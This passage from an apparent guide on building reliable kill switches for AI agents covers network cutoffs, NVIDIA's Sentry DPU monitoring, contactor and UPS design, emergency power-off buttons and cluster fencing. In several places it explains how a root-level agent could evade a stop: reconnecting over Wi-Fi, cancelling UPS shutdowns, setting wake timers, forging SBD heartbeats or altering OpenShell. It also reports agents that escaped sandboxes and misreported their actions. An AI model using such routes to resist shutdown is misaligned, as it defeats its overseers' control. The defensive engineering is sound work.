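- Connect the plug to a second router with its own mobile connection, and keep that router's password off the computer. This removes the shared router but still relies on the manufacturer's servers.
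- Keep the plug within reach and make sure that it has a button. Pressing the button usually works without any network.

The owner can test the arrangement by switching off the main router and then trying to turn the plug off from the phone. If that fails, the remote stop depends on the same network as the agent, and someone at home needs to know which plug to pull.

### Three ways to cut the connection

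Unplugging the uplink, the connection between a local network and the internet, at the router cuts off a remote model and any online service, but the agent can still reach other computers, storage drives and printers in the building. Unplugging the host's own cable cuts off those as well. Software cannot reconnect an unplugged cable, but the agent may have another route. An agent with root access can switch on the computer's Wi-Fi and join any network whose password is stored there, or use a phone connected by USB. Removing the Wi-Fi card, or disabling it in password-protected firmware settings, blocks the most likely alternative route.

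An administrator can remotely disable the host's port on a managed switch (one that accepts commands), with almost the same effect as unplugging the cable. The host's software can't turn the port on again without the switch's password. The command should reach the switch over the management network, because an operator who connects through the ordinary network might disable the port they are using. On many switches, the port comes back on when the switch restarts unless the administrator has saved the change. A server with two network cables needs both ports disabled.

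Filtering is more selective than cutting off the network. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and memory, so it can filter the host's traffic without relying on the host's operating system. For instance, it could block an agent's connections to a payment service while allowing the host to keep sending logs. NVIDIA, which makes DPUs under the name BlueField, describes using them as firewalls that accept or reject each connection according to its source, destination and type. This also works on encrypted traffic, because the firewall doesn't need to read the contents.

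| Method | What the agent loses | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugging the uplink | The internet, but not the local network | Someone in the room |
| Unplugging the host's cable | The internet and the local network, unless it has Wi-Fi | Someone in the room |
| Disabling the switch port | The same as unplugging the host's cable | Anyone with the switch's password |
| Filtering on a DPU | Only the connections that the operator chooses | Anyone who can administer the DPU |

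### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

In September 2026 NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which uses a DPU specifically to watch and stop agents. NVIDIA (2026) presents it as a response to reports from leading AI companies that agents had broken out of test environments, reached systems that should have been off limits, and in some cases misreported what they did. The company compares the platform to a web browser, which runs each page in its own restricted area of the computer, called a sandbox, because the page's code may be unsafe.

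The platform has a software layer and an optional hardware layer. The software layer is OpenShell, an open-source program for running agents. The company had introduced it that March, according to Waters (2026) in *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents*. OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox that limits the files and processes the agent can use. Mascellino (2026) explains in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* that a supervisor program next to each sandbox checks outgoing requests against the operator's rules. The agent can't change these rules from inside the sandbox. But OpenShell runs on the host, so an agent that escaped and gained root could alter it. A stop that relies on OpenShell alone is therefore in-band.

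The hardware layer, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4 DPU. NVIDIA (2026) describes a design in which the agent runs on a server's main processor and the DPU sits on that server's only route to the model. Sentry works roughly like this:

1. The agent program sends a request to the model, and the request passes through the DPU.
2. A component called DOCA Tower inspects the traffic in both directions. It is a proxy, a program that receives each message and decides whether to pass it on.
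3. Another component, DOCA Argus, reads parts of the host's memory to find out which programs are running and what they are doing.
4. Sentry compares the requests and the activity with the operator's policies.
5. If the agent goes beyond its limits, Sentry quarantines or stops it. NVIDIA says this takes milliseconds.

The memory inspection needs no software on the host. According to NVIDIA, the DPU reads the memory directly through its hardware connection. Argus identifies the Linux kernel version and uses a map for that version to find the kernel's records of programs, files and network connections. It then compares these records with a profile of normal behavior. It also calculates a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each program and checks it against a list of expected hashes.

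Sentry has an advantage over most stop paths for servers because an agent that depends on a remote model can't work without the route Sentry controls, whereas an ordinary stop command has to get through to take effect. The agent also can't avoid inspection by falsifying its own logs, because the DPU inspects the traffic directly. However, the DPU's separation from the host depends on who can administer the card. BlueField DPUs have a restricted mode that prevents the host's administrator from managing them, and an owner should confirm that it is on. Otherwise root on the host might reach the DPU, as it can reach many BMCs.

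### The limits of Sentry

Sentry can act only on misbehavior that it detects. Even if containment takes milliseconds, the agent can continue until Sentry detects the problem. At two actions a second, an agent detected after ten minutes will already have taken 1,200 actions.

Abnormal behavior is easier to recognize in programs that do the same thing every day. According to NVIDIA, Argus relies on the consistency of containers, which are packaged programs that should behave the same way whenever they start from the same package. A general-purpose agent has no such routine. One of the warning signs Argus detects is the start of a command shell, the program that runs typed commands, but an agent like OpenClaw starts shells as part of its ordinary work. The operator must either give up that warning sign or forbid shells and make the agent much less useful. Yue's agent used an email account it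 was allowed to use, so a rule about which services it could contact would not have caught the deletions, though a limit on their number might have.

Memory inspection can also miss things, because software with root access can change the kernel's records in the host's memory, as malware sometimes does to hide a program. This weakens NVIDIA's claim that the host's memory is "the authoritative source of truth" about what the system is doing. Checking the traffic as well is a partial remedy, since a hidden program still has to send its packets through the DPU.

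Sentry is complex software, with a proxy, a memory reader that has a map for each kernel version, and a system for applying policies. An AI-generated summary that accompanies NVIDIA's description adds that specialised AI models classify the agent's messages. Any of these parts could contain a flaw. NVIDIA states that attackers on the host cannot tamper with or bypass policies that BlueField enforces, but that is the manufacturer's own assessment. BMCs also run on a separate processor, and researchers have found many flaws in them. An owner who uses Sentry should also keep a simpler way to stop the agent, such as disabling its switch port or cutting the power.

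Most people who run agents at home can't use this design because it requires BlueField-4, which is built into NVIDIA's Vera Rubin server systems, not desktop computers. OpenShell is more widely available, and NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that partners including Microsoft were bringing it to PCs, but without the DPU an owner gets only the in-band layer. Even with the right card, running the model on the same machine as the agent program would weaken the design, because messages between them would never cross the network, where Sentry could block them. Sentry's memory inspection and control over outside connections could still help.

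A home user can get some of the same protection from a small separate firewall between the host and the rest of the network. The firewall can allow connections to the model provider and a few other services and reject everything else. It doesn't have to recognize misbehavior, but it can't prevent harm done through an allowed service. It only works if the agent doesn't have the firewall's password or another way onto the network.

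### What an agent can do without a network

With a remote model, cutting the network stops new instructions, but programs the agent has already started keep running. A script that is deleting old files, for example, will finish unless it needs the connection. With a local model, the agent can also go on deciding what to do next. Depending on its rights, it can still:

- read, change or delete files, including backups on a drive that is plugged in
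- run programs and write new ones
- operate equipment connected by cable, such as a printer or a robot arm
- change startup settings so that it resumes after a restart
- prepare messages or uploads that go out as soon as the connection returns

In Yue's case, disconnecting the Mac mini from the network would have stopped further deletions if the emails were on an online service, whether the model was local or remote. If the agent had been deleting files on the Mac mini's own disk, disconnecting it would not have stopped a local model from continuing.

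Some servers keep their files on networked storage, which a DPU can also control. In the system NVIDIA describes, a program called DOCA SNAP makes this storage look like a local drive, and another, DOCA Vault, checks each attempt to open, read or write a file. The check runs on the DPU, so it keeps working if an intruder takes over the host's operating system. It doesn't protect a drive that the host can reach without going through the DPU.

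Unlike cutting the power, cutting the network preserves the host's memory and unsaved work. That makes it a good first step when the model is remote or the agent's harmful actions all go through online services, though access keys copied elsewhere remain valid. If a local model has root and could damage files on the machine, the operator should cut the power first. Software can easily detect a lost connection, and a disconnected agent can keep working as long as the machine has power.

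## Cutting the electricity

Cutting a computer's power stops every program on it, and no software on the machine can prevent that. However, a switch can stick closed and leave the power on, and many machines have a second power source that takes over within milliseconds. Others restart automatically when the power returns.

### Relays and contactors

A relay's coil holds a metal contact in place while the coil carries current, and a spring pushes the contact back when that current stops. A contactor is a heavy-duty relay for mains equipment such as motors or racks of servers. It lets a small button on a low-voltage wire control mains current from a safe distance.

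Manufacturers label a contact "normally open" or "normally closed" by its position when the coil has no current. *Fail‑Safe Motor Circuits* describes this as the state of the device lying on a workbench. Current in the coil closes a normally open contact and opens a normally closed one.

To make a kill switch, an electrician runs the computer's supply through the contactor's normally open contacts, and the coil's current through a stop button that breaks the circuit when pressed. The computer has power only while the coil does. Pressing the button turns the computer off, and so does a broken wire, a loose terminal or a failure of the coil's own supply. Engineers call this design de-energise to trip. *Applying Fail-Safe Solutions to Protect Motor Control Systems* describes the same arrangement for motors, with guard doors and emergency stops in series with the coil, so a break anywhere in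 that circuit keeps the motor from running.

In the opposite design, called energise to trip, the coil carries no current until someone triggers a stop, so a broken wire goes unnoticed until then. The microcontroller that imitates a press of a PC's power button has this weakness. SEL, which makes protective relays for motors, warns that if a relay with this type of output fails or loses power, the motor keeps running without protection.

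De-energise to trip protects only against faults that interrupt the coil's current. If a crushed cable presses the two button wires together, the current bypasses the button, and pressing it no longer stops the machine. Factory equipment uses duplicate, monitored circuits to catch this fault, but a monthly test is more realistic at home. The design also causes false stops, because even a brief failure of the coil's supply can shut down the computer.

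A **latching relay** has two stable positions and needs current only to move between them. DigiKey's *Understanding the Difference Between Latching and Non-Latching Relays* recommends the non-latching type for safety systems that must return to a known state when power fails, although its coil uses more electricity and can overheat over time. A latching relay stays in its last position, so if its control wire breaks while the computer is on, the computer stays on. Some remotely controlled power strips use latching relays so that a fault in the strip's electronics doesn't shut down the servers. An owner who wants a stop that works when something breaks can check the data sheet for the relay type.

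### Welded contacts

A contactor can also fail to open because its contacts have melted together. Sprecher + Schuh's *Welded Contacts* (2014) lists four causes: switching more often than the contactor's specification allows, faults in the coil circuit, a short circuit, and old age. Rapid switching melts the silver alloy on the contact tips, which then stick together the next time they close. The coil still loses its current as it should, but the spring can't pull the contacts apart, so the computer keeps running.

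Computers put extra strain on contacts at startup, when their empty capacitors draw a surge of current. Intel's *Power Supply Design Guide*, which covers desktop PCs, limits this surge to what the power supply's own switch, fuse and rectifier can withstand. That limit does not protect an external contactor feeding ten computers, so the electrician has to choose one rated for all of them starting together.

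Safety designers often connect two contactors in series, as *Contactor weld monitor makes redundancy redundant* explains, so that either can break the circuit if the other welds. However, a short circuit sends the same large current through both and could weld both at once. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2009) says that contactors aren't normally designed to interrupt short circuits, so the circuit also needs a fuse or breaker. A welded contact goes unnoticed until someone tries to stop the machine, unless the contactor has an extra contact for monitoring, such as the one described in Schaltbau's *Mirror contacts*.

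### From the wall to the processor

A computer keeps running for a few hundredths of a second after the mains current stops. Its power supply first converts the alternating mains current to direct current at about 390 volts, which charges a large capacitor, according to TDK-Lambda, a manufacturer of power supplies. A second stage reduces this to the low voltages the mainboard needs. A cut then proceeds as follows:

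1. The mains current stops, but the capacitor keeps feeding the second stage, so the computer runs as before.
2. The capacitor's voltage falls, and it falls faster as it gets lower, because the second stage has to draw more current to deliver the same power.
3. The supply turns off its power-good signal, and the mainboard resets the processor. Intel requires this to happen at least a millisecond before the main voltages go out of range.
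4. The main voltages collapse. The standby voltage follows, ideally within two seconds.

STMicroelectronics' *Power supply HOLD-UP time* (2007) defines hold-up time as how long the output stays within its limits after the input disappears. Intel requires at least 12 milliseconds at full load for desktop PCs. For servers, 20 milliseconds is typical, according to Infineon's *Energy buffer circuit for hold-up extension and grid current shaping* (2025).

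An owner can estimate the hold-up time from the size of the capacitor. A capacitor of *C* farads charged to *V* volts stores ½*CV*² joules. If the second stage works until the voltage has dropped from *V*₁ to *V*₂, it can use the difference between the two energies. Dividing by the power *P* that the computer draws, in watts, gives the time in seconds:

*t* = *C*(*V*₁² − *V*₂²) / (2*P*)

This rearranges two of Infineon's design equations, which ignore losses in the second stage and small ripples in the voltage. For example, a 470-microfarad capacitor that falls from 390 to 300 volts would run a computer drawing 500 watts for about 29 milliseconds. The difference between the squared voltages is 62,100. Multiplying by 0.00047 farads gives 29.2, and dividing by 1,000, which is twice the power, gives 0.029 seconds. At 250 watts the computer would last twice as long.

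An agent that takes two actions a second needs 500 milliseconds for each, so the hold-up time hardly affects how much it can do. But the computer may keep running through the hold-up time if the operator flicks the power off and straight back on, so the operator should leave it off. The capacitor can also hold a dangerous charge long after the computer has stopped, so nobody should open a power supply to stop a computer. Infineon tells engineers to wait five minutes before touching its test boards and warns that dark indicator lights don't mean the capacitors are empty.

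### Batteries and second feeds

Unplugging a laptop doesn't interrupt its software, because the laptop switches to its battery. A mains switch can't turn the laptop off until the battery is empty, which takes four hours for a 60-watt-hour battery at 15 watts. Holding down the power button usually forces a laptop off, but few current laptops have a battery that the owner can pull out. A desktop is therefore a better choice for running an agent with wide access. Some small computers also draw power through a USB-C monitor or a network cable. An owner can check for this by pulling the main plug and seeing whether the machine stays on.

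An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the wall outlet and the computer and powers the computer from a battery when the mains fails. If the kill switch is on the wall side of the UPS, cutting the power activates the battery and the agent keeps running. Placing the switch between the UPS and the computer cuts off the battery as well.

Many UPSs also have a data cable that lets a computer monitor the battery and switch the outlets on or off. The *Instant commands* list for Network UPS Tools, a free program for managing these devices, includes a command that cancels a shutdown in progress. If the cable connects to the agent's host, an agent with root access may be able to send such commands. Connecting the cable to a different computer removes that risk, and a plain switch between the UPS and the host works in either case.

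Servers often have two or more power supplies, so that one can fail without stopping the machine. Network UPS Tools' *Configuration notes* describes a server with four power supplies, two connected to each of two UPSs. If either UPS shuts down, the server keeps running. To stop such a server, an operator must have both feeds off at the same time. One stop button can do this if it controls a contactor on each feed, and the owner can test it by checking that it stops the server when both feeds are live. If a technician later moves one plug to a third circuit, the button will no longer stop the server and the technician may not realize it, so cabling changes need particular care.

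In AI data centres, backup power may be inside the rack. Infineon describes battery units that keep the servers running while the building switches power sources. A switch at the end of a row of racks would leave those batteries connected, so the kill switch has to sit between the batteries and the servers or turn the batteries off too.

### Machines that restart themselves

Intel requires a PC's standby supply to be live whenever the mains is present and gives Wake on LAN, a feature that starts a computer when a particular network message arrives, as an example of its use. Cutting the mains removes the standby supply, so neither a network message nor a timer can start the machine while the power is off. They matter again once the power returns. There are three settings to check:

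- **Restart after a power failure.** PC firmware usually offers the same choices as a server's power restore policy, and an agent's host should stay off. Macs have a similar option, which people who use a Mac mini as a server often turn on.
- **Start at a set time.** The owner should disable the clock alarm in the firmware.
- **Start on a network signal.** Disabling Wake on LAN in the firmware prevents this, and so does unplugging the network cable, although some computers can also wake over Wi-Fi.

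A password on the firmware menu stops a passer-by from changing these settings, but on many machines a program running as root can set the clock alarm or turn on Wake on LAN from the operating system. The owner therefore can't be sure that the agent left the settings unchanged. The safest remedy is to leave the switch off until someone has inspected the disk. A switch that accepts a padlock also prevents a well-meaning colleague from turning it back on.

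A UPS also has its own restart setting. Network UPS Tools has one shutdown command that lets the outlets come back on when mains power returns and another that keeps them off. Someone stopping an agent needs the second, although ordinary users want the first so that their machines restart after an outage.

A contactor can prevent the restart without needing any settings. In a common circuit for workshop machines, pressing a start button energises the coil, and one of the contactor's own contacts then keeps current flowing through the coil. If the power fails for any reason, that contact opens, and when the mains returns, the coil stays off until someone presses the start button again.

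### Power strips, smart plugs and plain switches

A switched power distribution unit (PDU) is a rack power strip with a small built-in computer that turns individual outlets on and off over a network. It works even if the server's mainboard controller doesn't. Many models also measure the current from each outlet, which gives the operator evidence from outside the host that the server has stopped. A smart plug does a similar job for one device. The table uses the four questions about independence to compare both with a plain switch between the wall and the machine.

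| Question | Switched PDU | Smart plug that needs a cloud service | Plain switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent alter it? | With the PDU's password, or through a flaw in its firmware | With the password to the owner's account | No |
| Can the agent block it? | If it can disrupt the PDU's network | If it can disrupt the router or Wi-Fi | No |
| Can the agent give it orders in the operator's name? | With the PDU's password | With the account password or a saved login | No |
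| Can the agent undo its effect? | With the PDU's password | With the account password or a saved login | Only by persuading someone to switch it on |

A PDU on a separate management network is a good remote stop for a root-level agent but not for a credentialed one.

The smart plug is weaker because it also depends on the manufacturer's service, which can fail without interference from the agent. *Outage Chaos* (Grant and Hoffman-Andrews, 2026) describes a run of large outages in November 2026 that disrupted email, air travel and payments within a couple of weeks.

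An owner can connect a remote switch and a manual one in series, with the manual switch nearer the wall. The operator turns off the PDU or plug from a distance, and the first person to arrive turns off the manual switch. An agent with the password could restore power before the manual switch is turned off, but not afterwards.

Each switch needs a label that names the machine it controls, because staff who turn off the wrong one in an emergency could stop a neighbouring machine and leave the agent's running. In February 2026, someone doing electrical work at a data centre turned off the wrong breaker, and the hosting company DeluxHost (2026) lost power to its rack for about an hour.

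### The emergency power-off button

Many computer rooms have a large red emergency power-off (EPO) button that cuts the power to everything in them. It is meant to protect people, especially firefighters. Lamendola, in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips*, explains that shutting off a building's main supply doesn't remove all the power from a computer room, because an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) or a generator may still be feeding it. The EPO button cuts off those sources as well, so it can also stop an agent whose server has batteries and two power feeds.

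In the United States, the requirement comes from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, model rules published by the National Fire Protection Association. The article requires a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room, and a similar control that disconnects the room's own heating, ventilation and air conditioning and closes the fire and smoke dampers. According to EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC*, authorised staff and emergency responders must be able to reach the controls easily, and the lighting can stay on. The California Code of Regulations' *Disconnecting Means* sets a similar requirement for workplaces in the state, with an exception.

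The button controls the main disconnect and doesn't carry the room's current. The NFPA defines a remote disconnect control as a device and circuit that operate the main disconnect through a relay or equivalent. Some installations use an energise-to-trip breaker, whose trip coil needs current to open it. A loose control wire then doesn't cause a shutdown, but the owner has to test the circuit regularly.

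The code does not require the button in every computer room. *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a post by a building official using the name jar546, explains that designers may use simpler wiring methods if the room meets six conditions, one of which is the disconnect button. Designers who follow the ordinary wiring rules can leave it out. The draft of the 2026 edition moved the conditions to another section but kept this choice. The official admits to having required the button for years without realising it was optional, and says that none of the designers who objected knew either.

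Many designers leave out the emergency power-off button. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* reports that IT managers dread it because it adds a single point of failure to a network designed to have none. Two accidents illustrate the risk.

The first happened at a data centre used by the backup company Backblaze. According to Backblaze's *Don't Push That Button*, a security guard came in at 7:35 one evening and the door slammed behind the guard, which shook open the cover of the emergency power-off switch and set off alarms. The guard pressed the button, hoping to silence them. Power was back 28 minutes later, but Backblaze chose to check its more than 5,000 hard drives before putting them back into service, and expected this to take until the following evening.

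On 29 August 2021, a similar mistake stopped about half of the New York subway. The voltage at the subway's control centre dipped at 8:25 PM and some equipment stopped working. The transit authority's acting head, Janno Lieber, said the backup batteries had started as they should, according to CBS News' *Officials*. Then, at 9:06, someone pressed an emergency button that had no protective cover, and everything on one distribution unit lost power. Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* reports that staff took until 10:30 to reset the breakers and 11:15 to restore all systems. Investigators blamed the delay on poorly organised maintenance and the lack of a system for monitoring power distribution.

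In both cases the button cut the power immediately, even in New York, where the batteries were working. The harm came from how easy the button was to press by mistake and how much it switched off. A cover makes accidental presses less likely, although Backblaze's opened by itself. Backblaze considered locking the switch but rejected the idea because a locked switch would be useless in an emergency.

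Stopping one agent on one server doesn't require cutting power to the whole room. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off*, the rules for a server room with a covered button at each exit, reserves those buttons for situations that endanger people. An owner who wants to stop an agent can fit a similar button that cuts power only to the agent's rack. An accidental press would then disrupt much less, and the operator would have less reason to hesitate.

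### Lost data and the two-stage stop

Colgan and colleagues make cutting the power the last step in responding to an out-of-control AI because it is the least precise and most costly option. Cutting power to a single machine is far more precise, but it still erases anything held only in memory, including unsaved documents and evidence of what the agent was doing.

Cutting the power can also leave a file half written or lose data that a program had treated as saved. This happens because operating systems collect changes in memory and write them to disk in batches, and many drives hold recent data in a small memory of their own before storing it permanently. Modern file systems keep a journal, a record of changes in progress, which normally lets them repair their own structure at the next start, but the journal often doesn't cover the contents of files. Many server-grade solid-state drives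 contain capacitors that supply enough power to finish writing, but most consumer models do not.

A disk array can need a long repair after losing power. Network UPS Tools warns that if the power fails during a write, the array may have to compare and resynchronise its disks after it restarts. Large systems can also have trouble starting. In February 2026, a short circuit in cooling cables triggered UPS protection at a data centre of the AI cloud company Nebius, and some virtual machines then would not start because of conflicts over which machine their storage belonged to. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) reports that engineers worked on those conflicts late into the night and that the last customers recovered the following afternoon.

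Most of this damage is avoidable if the operating system has time to save its data first. The power supply's warning is far too short for this, since it may come only a millisecond before the voltages fail. The usual remedy is to shut the system down in an orderly way and then cut the power, a sequence that industrial safety standards also recognise.

Network UPS Tools automates a version of this for power failures. When the battery runs low, the computer that manages the UPS signals the others to shut down, waits up to 15 seconds for them to finish, and then shuts itself down. At the end of that shutdown, a script commands the UPS to cut the power. The sample script includes a suggestion to restart the computer if the UPS hasn't cut the power within two minutes, so that the computer doesn't get stuck. This sequence works well for a failing battery but would make a poor kill switch, because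 the final cut depends on a script on one of the machines.

A kill switch must cut the power after requesting a shutdown, regardless of how the host responds. A small controller outside the host, like the one that checks expiring permissions, can send an ordinary shutdown request, start a countdown, and release the contactor when the countdown ends.

The controller should ignore any message from the host that could extend or cancel the countdown. It can safely cut the power early if a meter shows that the machine is drawing only standby current, because an agent that faked this would only be shut off sooner. To set the countdown's length, the owner can time a few normal shutdowns with the usual programs open and double the longest time. A desktop might need 30 seconds, and a server running databases several minutes.

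The countdown gives a resisting agent advance notice, as *GracefulShutdown* does on a server, so the controller should have a second button that cuts the power immediately. Deciding to press it is much easier when there are backups on a drive that the host can't reach.

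## How server clusters confirm that a machine is off

A cluster is a group of servers that run a service together, so that another can take over when one fails. The servers often share the same files or database. When one of them stops responding, the others can't detect whether it has crashed or has only lost its network connection and is still writing. If another server takes over before the first has stopped writing, both may write to the same data and corrupt it. Administrators call this split brain.

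When a server in a cluster goes silent, another server can take over its work only after the cluster has fenced the silent one. Fencing means forcing the silent server out, usually by cutting its power, and confirming that it is out. It is also called STONITH, short for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head", where a node is a member server. According to Red Hat, no other cluster operation can run while fencing is in progress. Someone who has ordered an AI agent's machine to switch off also needs to know whether it worked, and can use much of what cluster engineers have learned.

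### A fencing operation step by step

Pacemaker is a widely used open-source program for managing clusters. Debian's *fencing.rst*, the fencing chapter of its manual, describes roughly this sequence:

1. The remaining servers lose contact with one server. Pacemaker checks that they have a quorum, normally more than half of the members, so that a cut-off minority can't fence the majority.
2. Pacemaker's fencing program, which runs on every server, finds out which devices can switch off the silent server.
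3. One of the remaining servers runs a driver for the chosen device. Cluster manuals call these drivers "fence agents", but they are ordinary scripts with no AI model. The driver logs in to the device, such as the server's BMC, and sends the order to switch off.
4. The driver checks the power state. The IPMI driver by default waits 2 seconds after the order, then allows up to 20 seconds for the state to change.
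5. If the attempt fails, Pacemaker can retry while time remains. The default limit of 60 seconds covers all attempts with that device, so an attempt that uses the whole minute leaves no time for another.
6. When the driver reports success, the remaining servers take over the work. If the device fails, Pacemaker tries the next method, if the administrator has configured one.

By default, the cluster restarts the fenced server, but administrators can choose to leave it off. According to a Red Hat feature request, someone who doesn't trust a server may want it to stay off until they have investigated. The same applies to a server that runs a misbehaving agent.

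Another server normally does the fencing. SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH* points out that a server that resets itself can't report the outcome afterwards. It would have to report success in advance, and that report would be false if the reset failed. An agent's message that it is about to shut down is equally poor evidence that its machine is off.

### What each method can confirm

A BMC can report the server's power state, but it shares the server's mains supply. If that supply fails, the BMC stops responding too. From outside, this looks the same as a network fault cutting off a server that is still running. SUSE warns that the cluster would then keep trying to fence the server indefinitely while all other operations waited. Debian therefore advises against using such a BMC as a server's only fencing device.

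A switched PDU has its own connections to the mains and the network, so it can still respond when the server and its BMC can't. However, it confirms only that an outlet is off. If someone has moved the server's plug to another outlet, the PDU can correctly report that the original outlet is off while the server is still running.

The third method, fabric fencing, protects shared data by cutting the server's access to shared storage or the network, but the server keeps running. For example, a storage system can refuse writes from that server. An administrator is expected to find out what went wrong before reconnecting the server, and ClusterLabs, the project behind Pacemaker, does not allow fabric fencing drivers to include a reboot command.

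| Method | What the device can confirm | What can go wrong | What an agent on the server can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, through the BMC | The server is off | The BMC loses power with the server and can't answer | Nothing, if the server is off |
| Power, through a PDU | The outlet is off | The server has another source of power | Nothing, if every source is off |
| Storage or network access | The connection is closed | The server has another route | Run programs and use its own disk |

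### A second method and a second power supply

Because any device can fail, Pacemaker lets administrators set the order in which it tries several methods. The manual's example has two database servers, each with a BMC and two power supplies connected to separate PDUs. Pacemaker tries the BMC first. If that fails, it tells both PDUs to switch off the server's outlets, and counts this as a success only if both report that the outlets are off. Otherwise it returns to the BMC and repeats the sequence until a method works or someone cancels the operation.

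A server with two power supplies stops only when both outlets are off at once, so Pacemaker restarts it by switching off every outlet before switching any back on. If switching the outlets back on fails, Pacemaker still counts the fencing as successful, because the server has already lost power.

Under Red Hat's *Support Policies for RHEL High Availability Clusters*, a device that switches off only one power supply to a server with shared storage doesn't meet the company's requirements if an independent supply outside the cluster's control could keep the server running.

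### False confirmations

ClusterLabs requires drivers to treat a timeout as a failure because "a timeout is an assumption, and we want a guarantee". The specification, also found in Debian's *FenceAgentAPI.md*, has separate status codes for a device that can't be contacted and, on hardware with a single outlet, a device that is reachable but off. A program that only checked whether a machine answered would confuse the two.

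Not all software has followed the rule. In a Red Hat bug report (2013), a command to switch off a host completed successfully even though the script meant to do it had failed. One test was to remove all power from the host and its fencing device. A developer replied that the command was "fire & forget", so success showed only that the script had started. The developer added that the software checked the host's power state separately. The IPMI driver's description, reproduced in the Pacemaker manual, also warns that the driver might report success before the server is off.

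Pacemaker can't detect such errors itself. A contributor to the ClusterLabs mailing list (2016) explained that it receives only the driver's status code, and that a fault in the driver or the device can produce a false success. An operator stopping an agent can reduce this risk by checking the result with a different device from the one that carried out the shutdown. For example, if a BMC reports that the server is off, a PDU that measures current should show that the server is drawing only standby power. If neither device responds, the operator should assume that the agent is still running and try the next method.

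When every device fails, a person can check the machine and confirm to the cluster that it is off. SUSE's manual describes a driver for this called "meatware", which displays a critical message and waits for the operator's confirmation. Red Hat warns that confirming a machine is off while it is still running can corrupt data and cause the cluster to fail. Someone who wants a service back quickly may be tempted to confirm without checking.

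### GitHub's undelivered stop commands

On 22 December 2012, a fault during work on network switches blocked traffic between many of GitHub's servers for about a minute and a half. According to GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012), the company kept its customers' files on pairs of servers, one active and one on standby. When traffic stopped, many servers lost contact with their partners, sent commands to switch them off, and tried to take over. Some commands never arrived because they depended on the same failed network.

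When the network recovered, each server in some pairs treated itself as the active one, and the two shut each other down. Staff then had to work out which server in each pair held the latest data, sometimes by starting one and reading its logs. Recovery took more than five hours.

The Pacemaker manual says that fencing devices must not rely on the cluster's own network. To keep the servers in a two-server cluster from shutting each other off, administrators can delay one server's fencing command so that the other's takes effect first. Neither measure replaces confirmation that the machine is off. If a stop command for an agent gets no answer, the operator can't tell whether the command or the reply was lost.

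### Storage-based fencing

SBD, which stands for STONITH Block Device or Storage-Based Death, fences servers without a BMC or PDU. The servers share about one megabyte of storage, with a message slot for each of up to 255 servers. To fence a server, another server writes an order such as "reset" or "off" into the target's slot. A program on the target checks the slot about once a second and carries out the order.

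The program also resets the server if it loses contact with the storage, since it could then miss an order. To keep a brief storage fault from resetting the whole cluster, administrators can use three storage devices, one of which can fail without causing a reset. Healthy servers that still have a quorum can also keep running without the storage. If the program crashes or freezes, it stops sending heartbeats to the server's watchdog timer, and the timer resets the server.

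These timeouts depend on one another. SUSE's current manual, *Changing the Configuration of SBD* (2026), requires the other servers to wait at least twice the watchdog timeout after writing an order, and the limit for the whole fencing operation to be at least 20% longer than that wait. It gives no standard values, but SUSE's *Storage protection and SBD*, which covers the previous version, uses a watchdog timeout of 15 seconds, a wait of 30 and a limit of 40. These values fit the current rules, which would require a limit of at least 36 seconds. SUSE (2012), a support note updated in 2025, recommends allowing at least 5 seconds before the cluster treats an unresponsive server as lost.

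With these values, and no extra delays, fencing a server called A would go like this:

| Seconds after A falls silent | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | The other servers detect the silence, and one writes a reset order into A's slot |
| About 6 | If A's SBD program is working, it reads the order and resets A |
| About 20 | If the program froze just before reading the order, A's watchdog expires and resets A |
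| 35 | The 30-second wait ends, and the other servers take over A's work |
| 45 | The operation would count as failed if it had not finished |

The wait leaves about 15 seconds between the latest expected reset and the takeover. But A never sends a reply. The program's manual page, Debian's *sbd*, says that an order is "considered delivered" once the wait is over. SBD therefore assumes that A has reset, which is the kind of assumption ClusterLabs wants its drivers to avoid. The assumption is reasonable for a faulty server, because the server would keep running only if both the SBD program and the watchdog failed.

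It isn't reasonable to rely on SBD to confirm that a root-level agent's machine is off, because the SBD program runs on that machine. An agent with root could replace the program and keep sending heartbeats to the watchdog, and after 35 seconds the other servers would treat the running machine as off. An agent with root on any member of the cluster can also overwrite orders in the shared slots. The remedy is to use SBD only for the faults it was designed for and to stop the agent by cutting the machine's power from outside.

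A reset can also cause split brain if A restarts quickly and rejoins the cluster before the wait is over. SUSE addresses this by delaying the start of SBD on the restarted server. A stricter setting keeps SBD from starting on a fenced server until an administrator clears its slot. Neither measure keeps an agent from starting with the operating system, so "off" is the better order to send to an agent's host.

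SBD can also work without shared storage. In that setup, a server that can no longer reach a majority of the cluster lets its watchdog reset it. This resembles an expiring permission, with the rest of the cluster as the supervisor. SUSE's example values for this setup are shorter: a watchdog timeout of 5 seconds and a wait of 10 seconds.

### Testing the stop path

Red Hat recommends testing a fencing device in four stages. The administrator logs in to the device by hand, runs the driver on its own, orders the cluster to fence a server, and finally causes a real failure, for instance by unplugging a network or power cable. Red Hat advises against simulating the failure by turning off the network connection in software, because this doesn't reproduce a typical fault. It also requires the administrator to make sure that fencing cuts the power immediately rather than shutting the server down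 in an orderly way.

SUSE recommends unplugging every server once to check that the cluster fences it. The cluster can also log in to each fencing device regularly to confirm that it still works. Every half hour is enough for most devices. Checking too often can cause trouble because, according to SUSE, some devices can't handle more than about ten connections a minute, and most accept only one session at a time. An administrator who stays logged in to a PDU could therefore block an emergency command.

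An owner can test an agent's stop path in the same way, by unplugging the BMC's network cable and then ordering a stop. The test shows whether the procedure moves on to the PDU or waits indefinitely for the BMC to respond.

### Cluster members with the power to fence one another

Fencing was designed for broken servers, not for software that might use the fencing devices itself. Red Hat states that by default any cluster member can fence any other with any device. Members need login details to do this. SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* (2026) warns that a device password is stored as plain text in the cluster's configuration and in the command history. SUSE suggests using a key file instead, but root can read that too.

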